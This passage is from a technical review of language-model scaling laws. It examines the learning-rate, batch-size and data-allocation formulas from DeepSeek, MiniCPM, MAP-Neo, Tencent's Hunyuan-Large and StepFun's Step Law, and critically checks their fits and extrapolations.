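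The near-match is probably a coincidence, for a reason Shulgin and colleagues themselves give. DeepSeek enlarged its models along with the training text, and larger models need lower learning rates, so the fall in learning rate may have little to do with the amount of text. StepFun's data supports this. In Li and colleagues' formula, the learning rate falls with model size and rises with the number of tokens. If both grow as DeepSeek's allocation law prescribes, the effect of size outweighs the effect of tokens, and the learning rate falls as $C^{-0.23}$, faster than in DeepSeek's own formula.

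Both formulas therefore lower the learning rate when a lab scales up the model and the training text together. If the lab instead keeps a small model and trains it for longer, DeepSeek's formula lowers the rate and StepFun's raises it. Shulgin and colleagues' theory supports a lower rate for the longer run, as does their small experiment. With a 160-million-parameter model and a fixed batch of 32 sequences, the best learning rate dropped from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens. But StepFun increased the batch size with the amount of text, and a larger batch allows a higher learning rate. Shulgin and colleagues can't yet say how much of the disagreement comes from such differences in method and how much from the simplifications in their theory.

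## MiniCPM and MAP-Neo: fits that call for more data per parameter

DeepSeek had estimated that the best ratio of training data to model size was close to DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter. Within weeks, researchers at Tsinghua University and the start-up ModelBest fitted DeepMind's equation to their own runs and got a ratio of 192. If they were right, even Chinchilla was about three times too large for its training budget. They posted the result in a blog on 1 February 2024. That April, in *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) described the full study and two small models meant for phones.

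### One long run, many finished models

The usual cosine schedule lowers the learning rate over a run length fixed in advance, so a developer has to train a model from scratch six times to measure its loss after six different amounts of text.

Hu and colleagues divided the run into three stages instead. In their warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises to its peak $\eta$ by step $W$, stays there until step $T$, and then falls until the last step, $S$:

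$$\text{rate}(s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{W}\,\eta & s < W \\ \eta & W \le s \le T \\ f(s-T)\,\eta & T < s \le S \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is any decreasing function. In trials with a 36-million-parameter model, the loss dropped steeply once the learning rate began to fall, and it ended at or below the loss of a cosine run of the same length. A decay over 10% of the tokens was enough, while 2.5% was too short. The developer can save the model before the decay, finish one copy by lowering its rate, and keep training another at the high rate. Repeating this during one long run gives a finished model at each branching point.

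Hu and colleagues say the method reduces compute from quadratic to linear, because testing $m$ model sizes on $m$ amounts of text takes $m$ long runs instead of $m^2$ separate ones. This leaves out the compute used by the decays. In their study, they branched off six decays per model, at 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. If the branch points were evenly spaced, a model with $N$ parameters needed $60N$ tokens for the main run and $21N$ for the six decays, or $81N$ in all. Six separate runs of the same lengths would have taken $231N$, nearly three times as much. The saving grows with more branches but levels off at about elevenfold, because each branch needs its own decay.

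Earlier versions of the idea include DeepSeek's schedule and a "trapezoidal" one from 2022. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports a larger test, which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with settings based on DeepSeek's formulas. The average benchmark score was 46.3 with a cosine schedule and 46.2 with a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. The two schedules also matched at 8 billion parameters, though that test covered only 12 billion tokens. Porian and colleagues dropped the decay altogether, which reduced the compute for a scaling experiment from $2.99 \times 10^{20}$ to $1.54 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, but their losses were clearly higher without it.

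### Batch size and learning rate

Before the scaling study, the MiniCPM team chose its training settings on small models. For the batch size it followed OpenAI's 2020 paper with a different aim. OpenAI's critical batch size rests on the assumption that more chips can always keep a step short. The MiniCPM team had a fixed number of chips, and doubling the batch almost doubled the time per step, so large batches saved hardly any time. It looked instead for the batch size that reaches a given loss with the fewest tokens. Experiments with models of 9 million, 30 million and 170 million parameters gave

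$$B = \frac{1.21 \times 10^9}{L^{6.24}}$$

At a loss of 3, MiniCPM's formula gives a batch size of 1.3 million tokens, close to the 1.1 million from OpenAI's formula. At a loss of 2.5, MiniCPM's gives 4.0 million and OpenAI's gives 2.7 million. The comparison is rough because the tokenizers differ. The team trained its 2.4-billion-parameter model with batches of about 4 million tokens.

MiniCPM needed no formula for the learning rate because it used Tensor Programs. This method rescales a model's initial values and learning rates to suit its width and depth, so the best base rate should stay the same as the model grows. The best rate stayed near 0.01 between 40 million and 500 million parameters, and a simple check at 2.1 billion gave the same result.

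### Where 192 comes from

The scaling study used six model sizes, from 0.04 to 2 billion parameters, with six branches each, for a total of 36 finished models. Hu and colleagues measured the loss on five held-out datasets, per byte of text instead of per token, so that others could compare it across tokenizers. They fitted DeepMind's loss equation, which has separate penalties for limited parameters and limited text. The average exponents were $\alpha = 0.29$ for parameters and $\beta = 0.23$ for text. The text penalty shrinks more slowly, so the text should grow slightly faster than the model as compute increases. With ten times the compute, the model should grow 2.8-fold and the text 3.6-fold.

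Hu and colleagues saw this as agreement with DeepMind, whose published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 lean the same way. Besiroglu and colleagues removed that lean when they refitted DeepMind's data the same month. The real disagreement was about the ratio itself, which follows from

$$\frac{N_{\mathrm{opt}}}{D_{\mathrm{opt}}} = K^2\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad K^2 = 0.01, \quad \eta = -0.10$$

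(This $\eta$ is an exponent, not the learning rate.) The constants make sense only if $N$ and $D$ are in billions. Take a model with 2 billion parameters and call its best number of tokens per parameter $r$. Then $C/6 = ND = 4r$, and

$$r = 100\,(4r)^{0.10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \left(100 \times 4^{0.10}\right)^{1/0.90} \approx 195$$

This is very close to the reported average of 192. If $N$ and $D$ were counted in individual parameters and tokens, the same constants would give 19,500. The match is partly luck, because the team printed $K^2$ to only one significant figure. Any value between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01, and those limits give 420 and 124.

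The formula's ratio of tokens to parameters rises with model size, from about 80 for the smallest model in the study to 195 at 2 billion parameters and 430 at 70 billion. Replacing DeepMind's 20 with a flat 192 would therefore be a misreading of the formula.

### Did the experiment measure the optimum?

The MiniCPM team never trained a model in this study to the ratio of tokens to parameters that its own formula predicts is best. The 36 measurements come from learning-rate decays that started at 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and the predicted optimum is 80 or more for every model size.

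The range includes 20, so the data could in principle show that 20 is too low. A smaller model at 60 tokens per parameter would then reach a lower loss than a larger one at 20, given equal compute. But the refitted DeepMind equation predicts tiny differences. At a budget of $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, moving from 20 to either 10 or 60 raises the loss by less than half a percent. Hu and colleagues also note that their curves miss the last checkpoints of two models, with 0.11 and 0.25 billion parameters. Those checkpoints are the measurements nearest the supposed optimum.

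Going further would have taken little additional compute. Training the smallest model at 192 tokens per parameter requires only 7 billion tokens and about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest model's longest run. In another experiment, the team trained this small model much longer and estimated that it could match a 170-million-parameter model with about four times the training compute. The team cites this as support for a high ratio. The extra training may be worthwhile for a developer who will run the model many times, but because it takes four times the compute to reach the same performance, the result is evidence about over-training, not the compute-optimal ratio.

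Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that if text grows roughly in step with model size in every run, both penalties shrink together, which makes it hard to estimate how much each contributes to the loss. Runs with very different ratios of text to model size make the two easier to separate. From the ratios alone, they calculate a condition number. Its square root is an upper limit on how many times more uncertain the split between the penalties can be than their combined effect. They accept condition numbers up to 100, which corresponds to a factor of 10. MiniCPM's design has a condition number of about 330, or a factor of about 18. DeepMind's design, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, has a condition number of 18, or a factor of about 4.

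They list the 192 ratio among the results that rest on a weakly determined split. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed the test, though they say that failing doesn't make a result wrong. DeepMind's runs pass, yet its published coefficients were faulty, so passing doesn't guarantee a correct result.

The parameter count may be another source of error. The study's model sizes leave out the vocabulary layers, as OpenAI's did in 2020. If the team used the 122,753-token vocabulary of its larger released model, the smallest model had 63 million parameters in its output layer and 36 million in the rest of the network. Counting that layer would lower the smallest model's range from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter to about 4 to 22. The change is small for a 2-billion-parameter model, so the omission can't explain the whole gap between Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and MiniCPM's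 192. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the same omission shifted the fit toward larger models, while MiniCPM's fit favors more data.

### The check against Llama 2

Hu and colleagues thought DeepMind's ratio was out of date because newer models can absorb more text. To test this, they read the loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models off a published chart and adjusted them by eye for the cosine schedule. They judged that the 13-billion-parameter model's curve was about to meet the 34-billion's at $10^{23}$ FLOP, and that the 34-billion's was about to meet the 70-billion's at $5 \times 10^{23}$. Taking the smaller model of each pair as the optimum gives 99 and 72 tokens per parameter. They called the estimate rough, and concluded that Llama 2's ratio was closer to theirs than to DeepMind's.

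The method probably overstates the ratio. Two models that reach the same loss with the same compute are on opposite sides of the IsoFLOP curve's lowest point, so the best size is between them. If the best size is their geometric mean, the same two crossings give 38 and 35 tokens per parameter, which is much closer to 20 than to 192.

Porian and colleagues used most of Llama 2's improvements, and with tuned settings their best ratios still ranged only from 11 to 22 tokens per parameter, so newer architecture alone doesn't seem to raise the ratio. Their models were small, but so were most of MiniCPM's. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports even lower ratios, 10 to 12 on two large collections of web text, with no clear trend as compute increased. Better filtering of the text didn't change the ratio beyond the margin of error. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023)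 found that about 20 was nearly optimal on the Pile, a public dataset.

Nobody has repeated the study on MiniCPM's data, so 192 could still be right for that data mixture and training recipe. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling studies and found that their best ratios differ, that details of the fit can change the conclusion, and that most studies leave out details needed to reproduce them. But a tenfold gap is unusual, and the experiments that tested both sides of the optimum put it far lower. MiniCPM's fit most likely extrapolated badly.

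If 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio, training at 192 with the same compute raises the loss by about 2% according to the refitted DeepMind equation, and by 3% according to a rule of thumb in *Cerebras-GPT*. By the refitted equation, that wastes nearly a third of the compute. But the model is also a third of the size it would be at 20, which may suit a developer building for phones.

### MAP-Neo's extra term

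A month after the MiniCPM paper, another team changed the equation itself. *MAP-Neo* (2024) describes an open model in Chinese and English from the research collective M-A-P, the University of Waterloo in Canada, Wuhan AI Research and the Chinese start-up 01.AI. The team trained models with 250 million, 460 million and 980 million parameters on a trillion tokens each, and fitted DeepMind's equation to their training losses. At large amounts of text, the real loss kept falling faster than the fitted curve. The team therefore added a term, and named the result the NEO scaling law:

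$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E - d\,\log D$$

The fitted $d$ was typically between 0.01 and 0.03. The new term has no lower bound, so the predicted loss falls below zero with enough text. The team admits this flaw and considers it harmless below hundreds of trillions of tokens.

The extra term also changes how to divide a budget. The condition for the best split becomes

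$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} + d$$

The left side shrinks as the model grows, but it can never fall below $d$. The best model size therefore has a ceiling, $(\alpha A/d)^{1/\alpha}$, and a lab near that ceiling should spend almost all further compute on training with more text. The ceiling comes from a term that the team added to improve the curve's fit, and it would be strange if it applied to language models in general.

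On the larger model that the team held back for testing, the NEO law explained 67% of the variation in loss and DeepMind's equation explained 43%. OpenAI's 2020 equation did worse than guessing the average. But on the training data, the NEO law had a higher Huber loss, an error measure that limits the influence of outliers, at 0.296 against 0.167 for DeepMind's equation. The NEO law becomes DeepMind's equation when $d = 0$, so its Huber loss could not have been higher if the fit had minimised that measure. Either the team minimised something else or its software stopped too early, as DeepMind's had.

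The MAP-Neo team attributes the faster fall in loss to its diverse, high-quality text. Its law also fitted DeepSeek's models, which were trained on a similar mixture, better than DeepMind's equation did. DeepMind's equation already worked well on OLMo, which was trained mostly on English. The learning rate could explain the faster fall more simply. The team used a cosine schedule for the main phase of its large model's training. If the small models had one too, their losses were too high in mid-run and fell quickly towards the end as the rate came down. In a fit to the whole curve, that drop could look like a benefit of more text. The MiniCPM team had avoided this by measuring models only after their learning rate had decayed.

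### What the two teams built

For a budget of $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the NEO law gave an optimum of 10 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 0.6597. The MAP-Neo team chose 7.8 billion parameters and 3.07 trillion tokens so that others could compare the model with Meta's Llama models. The predicted loss for this plan was 0.6618, only 0.0021 above the optimum, and the actual loss was 0.6591. An error of 0.4% is good for a forecast at about 24 times the compute of the largest small run, but it is bigger than the predicted difference between the two plans, so the result can't show that 10 billion was the better size.

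The table compares the plans with the sizes that different rules give for the same compute. (The NEO optimum is for the slightly larger budget above.)

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Optimum by the team's own law | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Size by OpenAI's 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-1.2B | 917 | 2.5 billion, 0.52 trillion tokens | 8.1 billion | 21 billion |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | 458 | 3.5 billion, 0.76 trillion tokens | 11 billion | 35 billion |
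| MAP-Neo 7B | 393 | 10 billion, 2.5 trillion tokens | 35 billion | 176 billion |

All three models are smaller than even their own teams' laws recommend. The MiniCPM team trained both of its models on 1.1 trillion tokens and doesn't show how it would calculate their sizes from its law. It wanted models that run on phones, and the larger one takes up 2 gigabytes after compression. The team acknowledges that it never trained a large model to test the law. MAP-Neo's developers borrowed from MiniCPM too, but they took the shape of the learning-rate decay for the last phase of training, not the ratio of data to parameters.

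Developers have since trained models on far more than 192 tokens per parameter, without needing a scaling law under which that much data is optimal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives figures for 257 models whose developers published both parameter and token counts. The median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, and the median one with 10 to 100 billion on 210.

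## Tencent's Hunyuan-Large: a model sized by a refitted law

The MiniCPM and MAP-Neo teams built models well below the sizes their own scaling laws recommended, but Tencent, the internet company behind WeChat, came within about 10% of the size its law recommended. In November 2024 it released Hunyuan-Large, an open mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 389 billion parameters. An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so Hunyuan-Large uses only 52 billion of its parameters on any one token. Tencent published its compute formula, the law it fitted, the optimum the law gave, and its reason for building a slightly different model.

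### Counting the compute

The usual shortcut, $C \approx 6ND$, leaves out the compute used by attention, which grows with the length of the input. An MoE model activates few parameters for its width and depth, and $N$ counts only those, so attention can take up a large share of the compute. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the shortcut in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, a study from Fudan University and the social media company Xiaohongshu. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, they tested designs that use 7 to 17 FLOP per activated parameter on each token, rather than the shortcut's 6.

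DeepSeek had dealt with attention by replacing $N$ with the compute per token. Tencent kept $N$, as the number of activated parameters, and changed the formula:

$$C = 9.59\,ND + 2.3 \times 10^8\,D$$

The second term is a fixed amount of compute per token. It makes up 71% of the compute for a model with 10 million activated parameters, 2% for one with a billion, and almost none for larger models. The shortcut would count only 18% of the smallest model's compute but 61% of the billion-parameter model's. Because this error varies with model size, it changes the slope of the fitted line, as OpenAI's omission of the output layer did.

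For a large model, the shortcut underestimates compute by a nearly constant factor of about 1.6. Training 58.1 billion activated parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens takes $1.95 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the shortcut and $3.12 \times 10^{24}$ by Tencent's formula. A team that booked its chips by the shortcut would run out of time after 3.5 trillion tokens.

### From small runs to a law

Tencent then corrected for batch size with OpenAI's critical batch size $B_{\mathrm{crit}}$, beyond which larger batches mostly waste compute. By OpenAI's theory, a run with batch size $B$ that used compute $C$ could have reached the same loss with as little as

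$$C_{\min} = \frac{C}{1 + B/B_{\mathrm{crit}}}$$

The correction matters because $B_{\mathrm{crit}}$ grows as the loss falls. With batches of a million tokens and OpenAI's constants, $C_{\min}$ is 52% of the actual compute for a run that ends at a loss of 3, and 72% for one that ends at 2.5. Without the correction, runs that end at a higher loss would appear to need more compute than they do.

Tencent trained models with 10 million to 1 billion activated parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, drew DeepMind's IsoFLOP curves, and fitted power laws to their lowest points:

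$$N_{\mathrm{opt}} = 0.0059\,C^{0.5305}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{opt}} = 3.2\,C^{0.50}$$

Under the refitted law, with ten times the compute, the model grows 3.4-fold and the training text 3.2-fold. This is close to DeepMind's rule of growing both equally, although the batch correction came from OpenAI.

The exponents add up to 1.03, while Tencent's compute formula requires a sum very close to 1 for large models, so the two equations can't both be right at every budget. The recommended model size and amount of text would use only about 81% of the compute at $10^{20}$ FLOP, but they match the budget Tencent cared about to within about 1%.

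That budget follows from the reported optimum of 58.1 billion activated parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens, which takes $3.12 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Putting it back into the two equations gives 58.2 billion parameters and 5.65 trillion tokens, so the published figures are consistent. Strictly speaking, a law fitted to $C_{\min}$ gives the minimum number of training tokens, and a real run needs more. Batches a quarter of the critical size would require 25% more, or 7 trillion tokens. Tencent did train on 7 trillion tokens, but it gave a different reason for using that many.

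The optimum has 96 tokens per activated parameter, nearly five times Chinchilla's ratio. The comparison is loose because the idle experts also store what the model learns. If those experts reduce the penalty for having few activated parameters, the optimum under DeepMind's equation shifts towards a smaller activated model and more text.

### Why 52 billion and not 58

Tencent chose 52 billion activated parameters and 7 trillion tokens. It argued that a model somewhat smaller than the optimum loses little because the IsoFLOP curve is flat near its lowest point, an observation it credited to Meta. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports IsoFLOP experiments from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, in which the curves became flatter around the minimum as compute increased.

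DeepMind's loss equation explains both facts. Near the optimum, a model $x$ times the best size, trained with the same compute, raises the reducible loss (the part above the floor $E$) by a fraction of about

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}\,(\ln x)^2$$

Because the penalty grows with the square of the departure, small departures add only a tiny penalty. The curve flattens with scale because the reducible loss shrinks, by about a third for every tenfold increase in compute if the refitted exponents hold.

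| Plan | Activated parameters | Tokens | Tokens per activated parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's optimum | 58.1 billion | 5.6 trillion | 96 | $3.12 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 52 billion on the same budget | 52 billion | 6.3 trillion | 120 | $3.12 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Hunyuan-Large, as trained | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 135 | $3.49 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 20 tokens per activated parameter | 128 billion | 2.6 trillion | 20 | $3.12 \times 10^{24}$ |

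Loss changes little near the optimum, which justifies the second row of the table, where the lab uses the same compute to train a smaller model on more text. Tencent went further and used 12% more compute than its optimum required. For that larger budget, its law gives 62 billion parameters and 6.0 trillion tokens, so the finished model is 16% smaller than the best size. By the approximation above, with DeepMind's refitted exponents, the smaller size raises the reducible loss by only 0.2%, while the extra compute lowers it by about 2%. These numbers are rough because the exponents come from dense models. When in use, the finished model needs about 10% less compute per token than the optimal model for the original budget.

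The law probably did set the model's number of activated parameters. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model had an obvious rival in Llama 2, but no prominent MoE model of the time had 52 billion activated parameters for Tencent to match. The law doesn't explain the other 337 billion parameters, though, because it doesn't include total size.

### How far the fit had to reach

Hunyuan-Large has 52 times as many activated parameters as the largest model in Tencent's experiments, and the gap in compute is much wider. The largest run those ranges allow, a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, takes about $10^{21}$ FLOP, some 3,200 times less than Hunyuan-Large's budget. The gap is larger still because an IsoFLOP curve needs models on both sides of the optimum. For a curve to include a model half the optimal size trained on no more than 100 billion tokens, its budget can't exceed about $1.8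 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 17,000 times less than Hunyuan-Large's. DeepSeek extrapolated by a factor of 2,700, and DeepMind by 190 for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that extrapolating over many orders of magnitude involves significant uncertainty.

Wan and colleagues refitted the allocation law on MoE models with up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and got $D_{\mathrm{opt}} = 22.9\,C^{0.456}$. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, where both teams had data, their law gives 31 billion tokens and Tencent's gives 32 billion. At Tencent's budget, their law gives 3.4 trillion tokens and Tencent's gives 5.6 trillion. If compute per parameter per token is the same as Tencent's, the lower token count allows a model with 95 billion activated parameters. The two teams used different model designs, so the gap doesn't show that either law is wrong, but two careful fits that nearly agree on small runs can lead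 to model sizes more than 60% apart at a larger budget.

Here too, loss changes little near the best model size, so a moderate error in size does little harm. If Wan and colleagues' law were correct for Hunyuan-Large's design, a model with 58 billion activated parameters would have a reducible loss about 1.5% above the minimum. Tencent therefore had little need to know the best size to within 10%, and could not have known it that precisely.

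### The learning rate rises, then falls

Tencent's researchers also reworked OpenAI's theory of batch size. In 2018 OpenAI had derived the best learning rate for plain gradient descent:

$$\eta_{\mathrm{opt}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1 + B_{\mathrm{noise}}/B}$$

$B_{\mathrm{noise}}$ measures how noisy the gradients (the directions for adjusting the parameters) are, and roughly equals the critical batch size. Larger batches reduce the noise, so the best rate climbs and then levels off. But labs mostly train language models with Adam, an optimizer that follows the sign of each gradient more than its size. Once a batch is large enough to get a sign right, more text adds nothing to that step. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, treated Adam as a pure sign-follower and derived

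$$\eta_{\mathrm{opt}} = \frac{2\,\eta_{\max}}{\sqrt{B_{\mathrm{noise}}/B} + \sqrt{B/B_{\mathrm{noise}}}}$$

Here the best learning rate peaks at $B_{\mathrm{noise}}$ and then falls. It is 80% of the peak at either a quarter of that batch size or four times it, whereas OpenAI's formula gives 20% and 80% of its maximum, respectively. For much larger batches, a separate result applies, and the best learning rate settles at a constant.

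The Tencent team tested the formula on two image classifiers, a small GPT-2-style model and an MoE language model trained with batches of 192,000 to 12 million tokens. The best learning rates fell once batches grew past the predicted peak, and on one of the image classifiers the peak moved to larger batches as training progressed. But on the GPT-2-style model, an older OpenAI approximation, in which the best rate never falls as batches grow, fitted nearly as well.

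In *When Batch Size Increases, How Should the Learning Rate Change Accordingly?*, 苏剑林 (2024) points out a weak step in the derivation. It assumes that the batch is far below a limit that differs for every parameter, so the batch would have to be far below the smallest of these limits. With a milder averaging assumption, 苏剑林 finds that the best learning rate can also keep rising as the batch grows, depending on how strongly the parameters interact.

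A second objection concerns the critical batch size, on which Tencent's correction of compute depends. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, holding the learning rate constant after warmup. In OpenAI's theory, larger batches always need more text to reach a given loss. In these runs they needed more early on, but less at lower losses. However, the team used the same learning rate for every batch size, while OpenAI's theory assumes the best rate for each, so some of the reversal may be due to a rate too high for small batches.

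Tencent used its learning-rate formula to train Hunyuan-Large. One shared expert processes every token, while each of the 16 specialised experts processes only about a sixteenth of them and so effectively trains on much smaller batches. For small batches, the formula makes the best learning rate proportional to the square root of the batch size, which would give the specialised experts a quarter of the shared expert's rate. Tencent therefore trained them at a lower rate than the shared expert.

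Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, later found a related effect in 1,800 training runs. In *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that models using a smaller fraction of their experts need a lower learning rate and a larger batch, even with the same number of activated parameters and the same training text. They also attribute this to each expert processing fewer tokens per step, but they set one learning rate for the whole model.

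### A law with five inputs

In 2025 a team from Tencent's Hunyuan group, including three authors of the learning-rate study, tried to cover what the 2024 law left out. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, predict the loss from the text $D$, the total parameters $N_t$, the activated parameters $N_a$, the number of experts $G$ that run on each token, and the share $S$ of those that are shared by all tokens:

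$$L = \left(eG + \frac{f}{G} + mS^2 + nS\right)\left(\frac{1}{N_t^{\alpha}} + \frac{k}{N_a^{\alpha}} + h\frac{N_a}{N_t}\right) + \frac{a}{N_t^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{N_a^{\alpha}} + \epsilon$$

The last four terms are DeepMind's equation with an extra penalty for having few activated parameters. The first bracket describes the expert layout and has its minimum at $G = \sqrt{f/e} \approx 6.8$ and $S = -n/2m \approx 0.31$, regardless of model size. Zhao and colleagues report an average error in the loss of 0.006 across 446 experiments, compared with 0.015 and 0.018 for two earlier MoE laws that they refitted to the same data.

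Hunyuan-Large has a poor layout by this law, because only two experts run on each token, one of them shared. At its size, a layout with seven active experts, two of them shared, would lower the predicted loss by about 0.015, a little over half the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla on DeepMind's equation. With 389 billion total parameters, a budget of $3.12 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the recommended layout, the law predicts the lowest loss at about 48 billion activated parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens, close to what Tencent built in 2024. With Hunyuan-Large's actual layout, the lowest loss is at 32 billion activated parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

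These results are tentative. The largest model in the main experiments had 3.4 billion total parameters, and the largest in the validation runs had 9 billion. The equation has 12 constants fitted to 268 of the runs, whereas DeepMind fitted five constants to over 400 models. Wan and colleagues warn about this trade-off in MoE laws generally. Zhao and colleagues list a single peak learning rate and batch size for models of very different sizes. Tencent's earlier study and Ant Group's later one suggest that the best settings change with the design, so some of the apparent advantage of one layout over another could come from the settings.

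The penalty on $N_a/N_t$ also needs careful interpretation, because the team increased the activated parameters by making the experts larger and fewer, which eventually harms the model. If a developer instead activates more experts of the same size, $G$ changes too, and the loss generally falls. Tencent's researchers had already applied a similar approach to number formats. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 law from their group that predicts the loss of models trained with low-precision arithmetic. Baidu had tried in 2017 to estimate how much accuracy models lose in return for the savings from such arithmetic.

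## StepFun's laws for training settings and loss

Tencent's comparison of expert layouts was uncertain partly because a poor learning rate or batch size can make a good design look bad. In March 2025, StepFun published Step Law, a pair of formulas for the best learning rate and batch size. In June it published Farseer, an equation for the loss based on about 1,000 models, whose settings it chose with help from Step Law.

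### How StepFun fitted Step Law

Li and colleagues trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and about 100 trillion tokens. For each model size and amount of text, they trained many copies with different learning rates and batch sizes and looked for the one with the lowest loss. The learning rates ran from 0.0007 to 0.0078, the batches from 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens, and the amounts of text from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. The study describes seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, although its table of dense models starts at 215 million.

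Plotted against the two settings, the loss formed a bowl with a single, fairly flat bottom, so a small error in either setting does little harm. The best batch size grew with the amount of text and hardly depended on the size of the model. The best learning rate depended on both. Li and colleagues assumed power laws, written here in logarithms:

$$\log \eta = \log c + \alpha \log N + \beta \log D, \qquad \log B = \log d + \gamma \log D$$

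Here $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, $B$ the batch size in tokens, and $N$ the number of parameters outside the vocabulary layers. The team fitted the lines by ordinary least squares on 1,000 random resamples of the data and averaged the results:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}\,D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

A model with ten times the parameters needs about a fifth of the learning rate. Training on ten times as much text requires twice the learning rate and a batch 3.7 times as large.

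### The test case and the rival laws

The team kept one case out of the fit, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. For this model the formulas give

$$\eta = 1.79 \times (10^9)^{-0.713} \times (10^{11})^{0.307} \approx 0.0016$$

$$B = 0.58 \times (10^{11})^{0.571} \approx 1.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

To find the true optimum, Li and colleagues trained this model 120 times with different settings. That took about $7.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek needed to train its 7-billion-parameter model. They scored Step Law and its rivals by how much higher the loss was with each one's settings than the lowest loss they had found. The last column of the table converts that error into wasted text, but only roughly, because the conversion uses the refitted DeepMind equation.

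| Law, as StepFun names it | Learning rate depends on | Batch size depends on | Excess loss | Share of text wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Parameters | Loss | 0.951% | 26% |
| Microsoft | Parameters and text | No formula | 0.925% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | Compute | Compute | 0.926% | 25% |
| Porian | Parameters | Parameters | 0.371% | 11% |
| MiniCPM | No formula | Loss | Not given | – |
| Meituan | Loss | Loss | Not given | – |
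| Step Law | Parameters and text | Text | 0.094% | 3% |

(The Meituan law comes from a 2024 comparison of dense and MoE models, not from the company's reconstruction of OpenAI's equations.)

An excess of 0.094% is about as low as anyone needs, since Ant Group's researchers later counted any settings within 0.1% of the lowest loss as near-optimal. The ranking of the other laws is less reliable, because StepFun ran the comparison on its own data, tokenizer and training schedule. That schedule always lowers the learning rate to 0.00001, while the usual one lowers it to a fraction of its peak. The usual schedule favours lower peaks, so formulas fitted under it will give peaks that look too low in StepFun's test. Li and colleagues credit the Porian law's good result partly to a final learning rate close to theirs. Microsoft's law is at a further disadvantage because it gives no batch size, so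 anyone scoring it has to get one from elsewhere.

The test case also suits a law that takes the amount of text as an input, because the model is heavily over-trained at 100 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek's formulas assume a compute-optimal model. The next table compares the two laws on pairs of plans that use the same compute. The second plan in each pair is the one DeepSeek's allocation law recommends for that budget.

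| Plan | Compute (FLOP) | Step Law | DeepSeek's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.0016; 1.1 million tokens | 0.00079; 1.8 million tokens |
| 2.2 billion parameters, 45 billion tokens | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.00072; 0.7 million tokens | 0.00079; 1.8 million tokens |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.0010; 6.1 million tokens | 0.00042; 9.2 million tokens |
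| 30 billion parameters, 0.47 trillion tokens | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.00023; 2.7 million tokens | 0.00042; 9.2 million tokens |

For the test model, DeepSeek's formula gives half the learning rate that Step Law does. For the compute-optimal model at the same budget, the two rates are within 10% of each other. Much of DeepSeek's apparent error in the learning rate therefore comes from applying its formula to a kind of model it wasn't meant for. The batch sizes differ for both models, and more so for the compute-optimal one. At the larger budget, the learning rates differ on both plans, but there Step Law is being applied far outside the range of its experiments.

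### Other shapes, experts and languages

Li and colleagues tested the formulas on different training text as well as different model shapes. They replaced part of the English text with Chinese in some runs and with computer code in others, where code made up as much as 57% of the mix. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.25% of the best.

For mixture-of-experts models, Step Law's error was up to 0.5%, and DeepSeek's formulas had more than four times the error. StepFun tested 16 combinations of design and training length, all with about 2.15 billion total parameters. Some models activated 1 of 89 experts on each token and others 3 of 8. The team concluded that Step Law works at any sparsity, but these models trained on at most 20 billion tokens, fewer than 10 per parameter, counting the idle experts.

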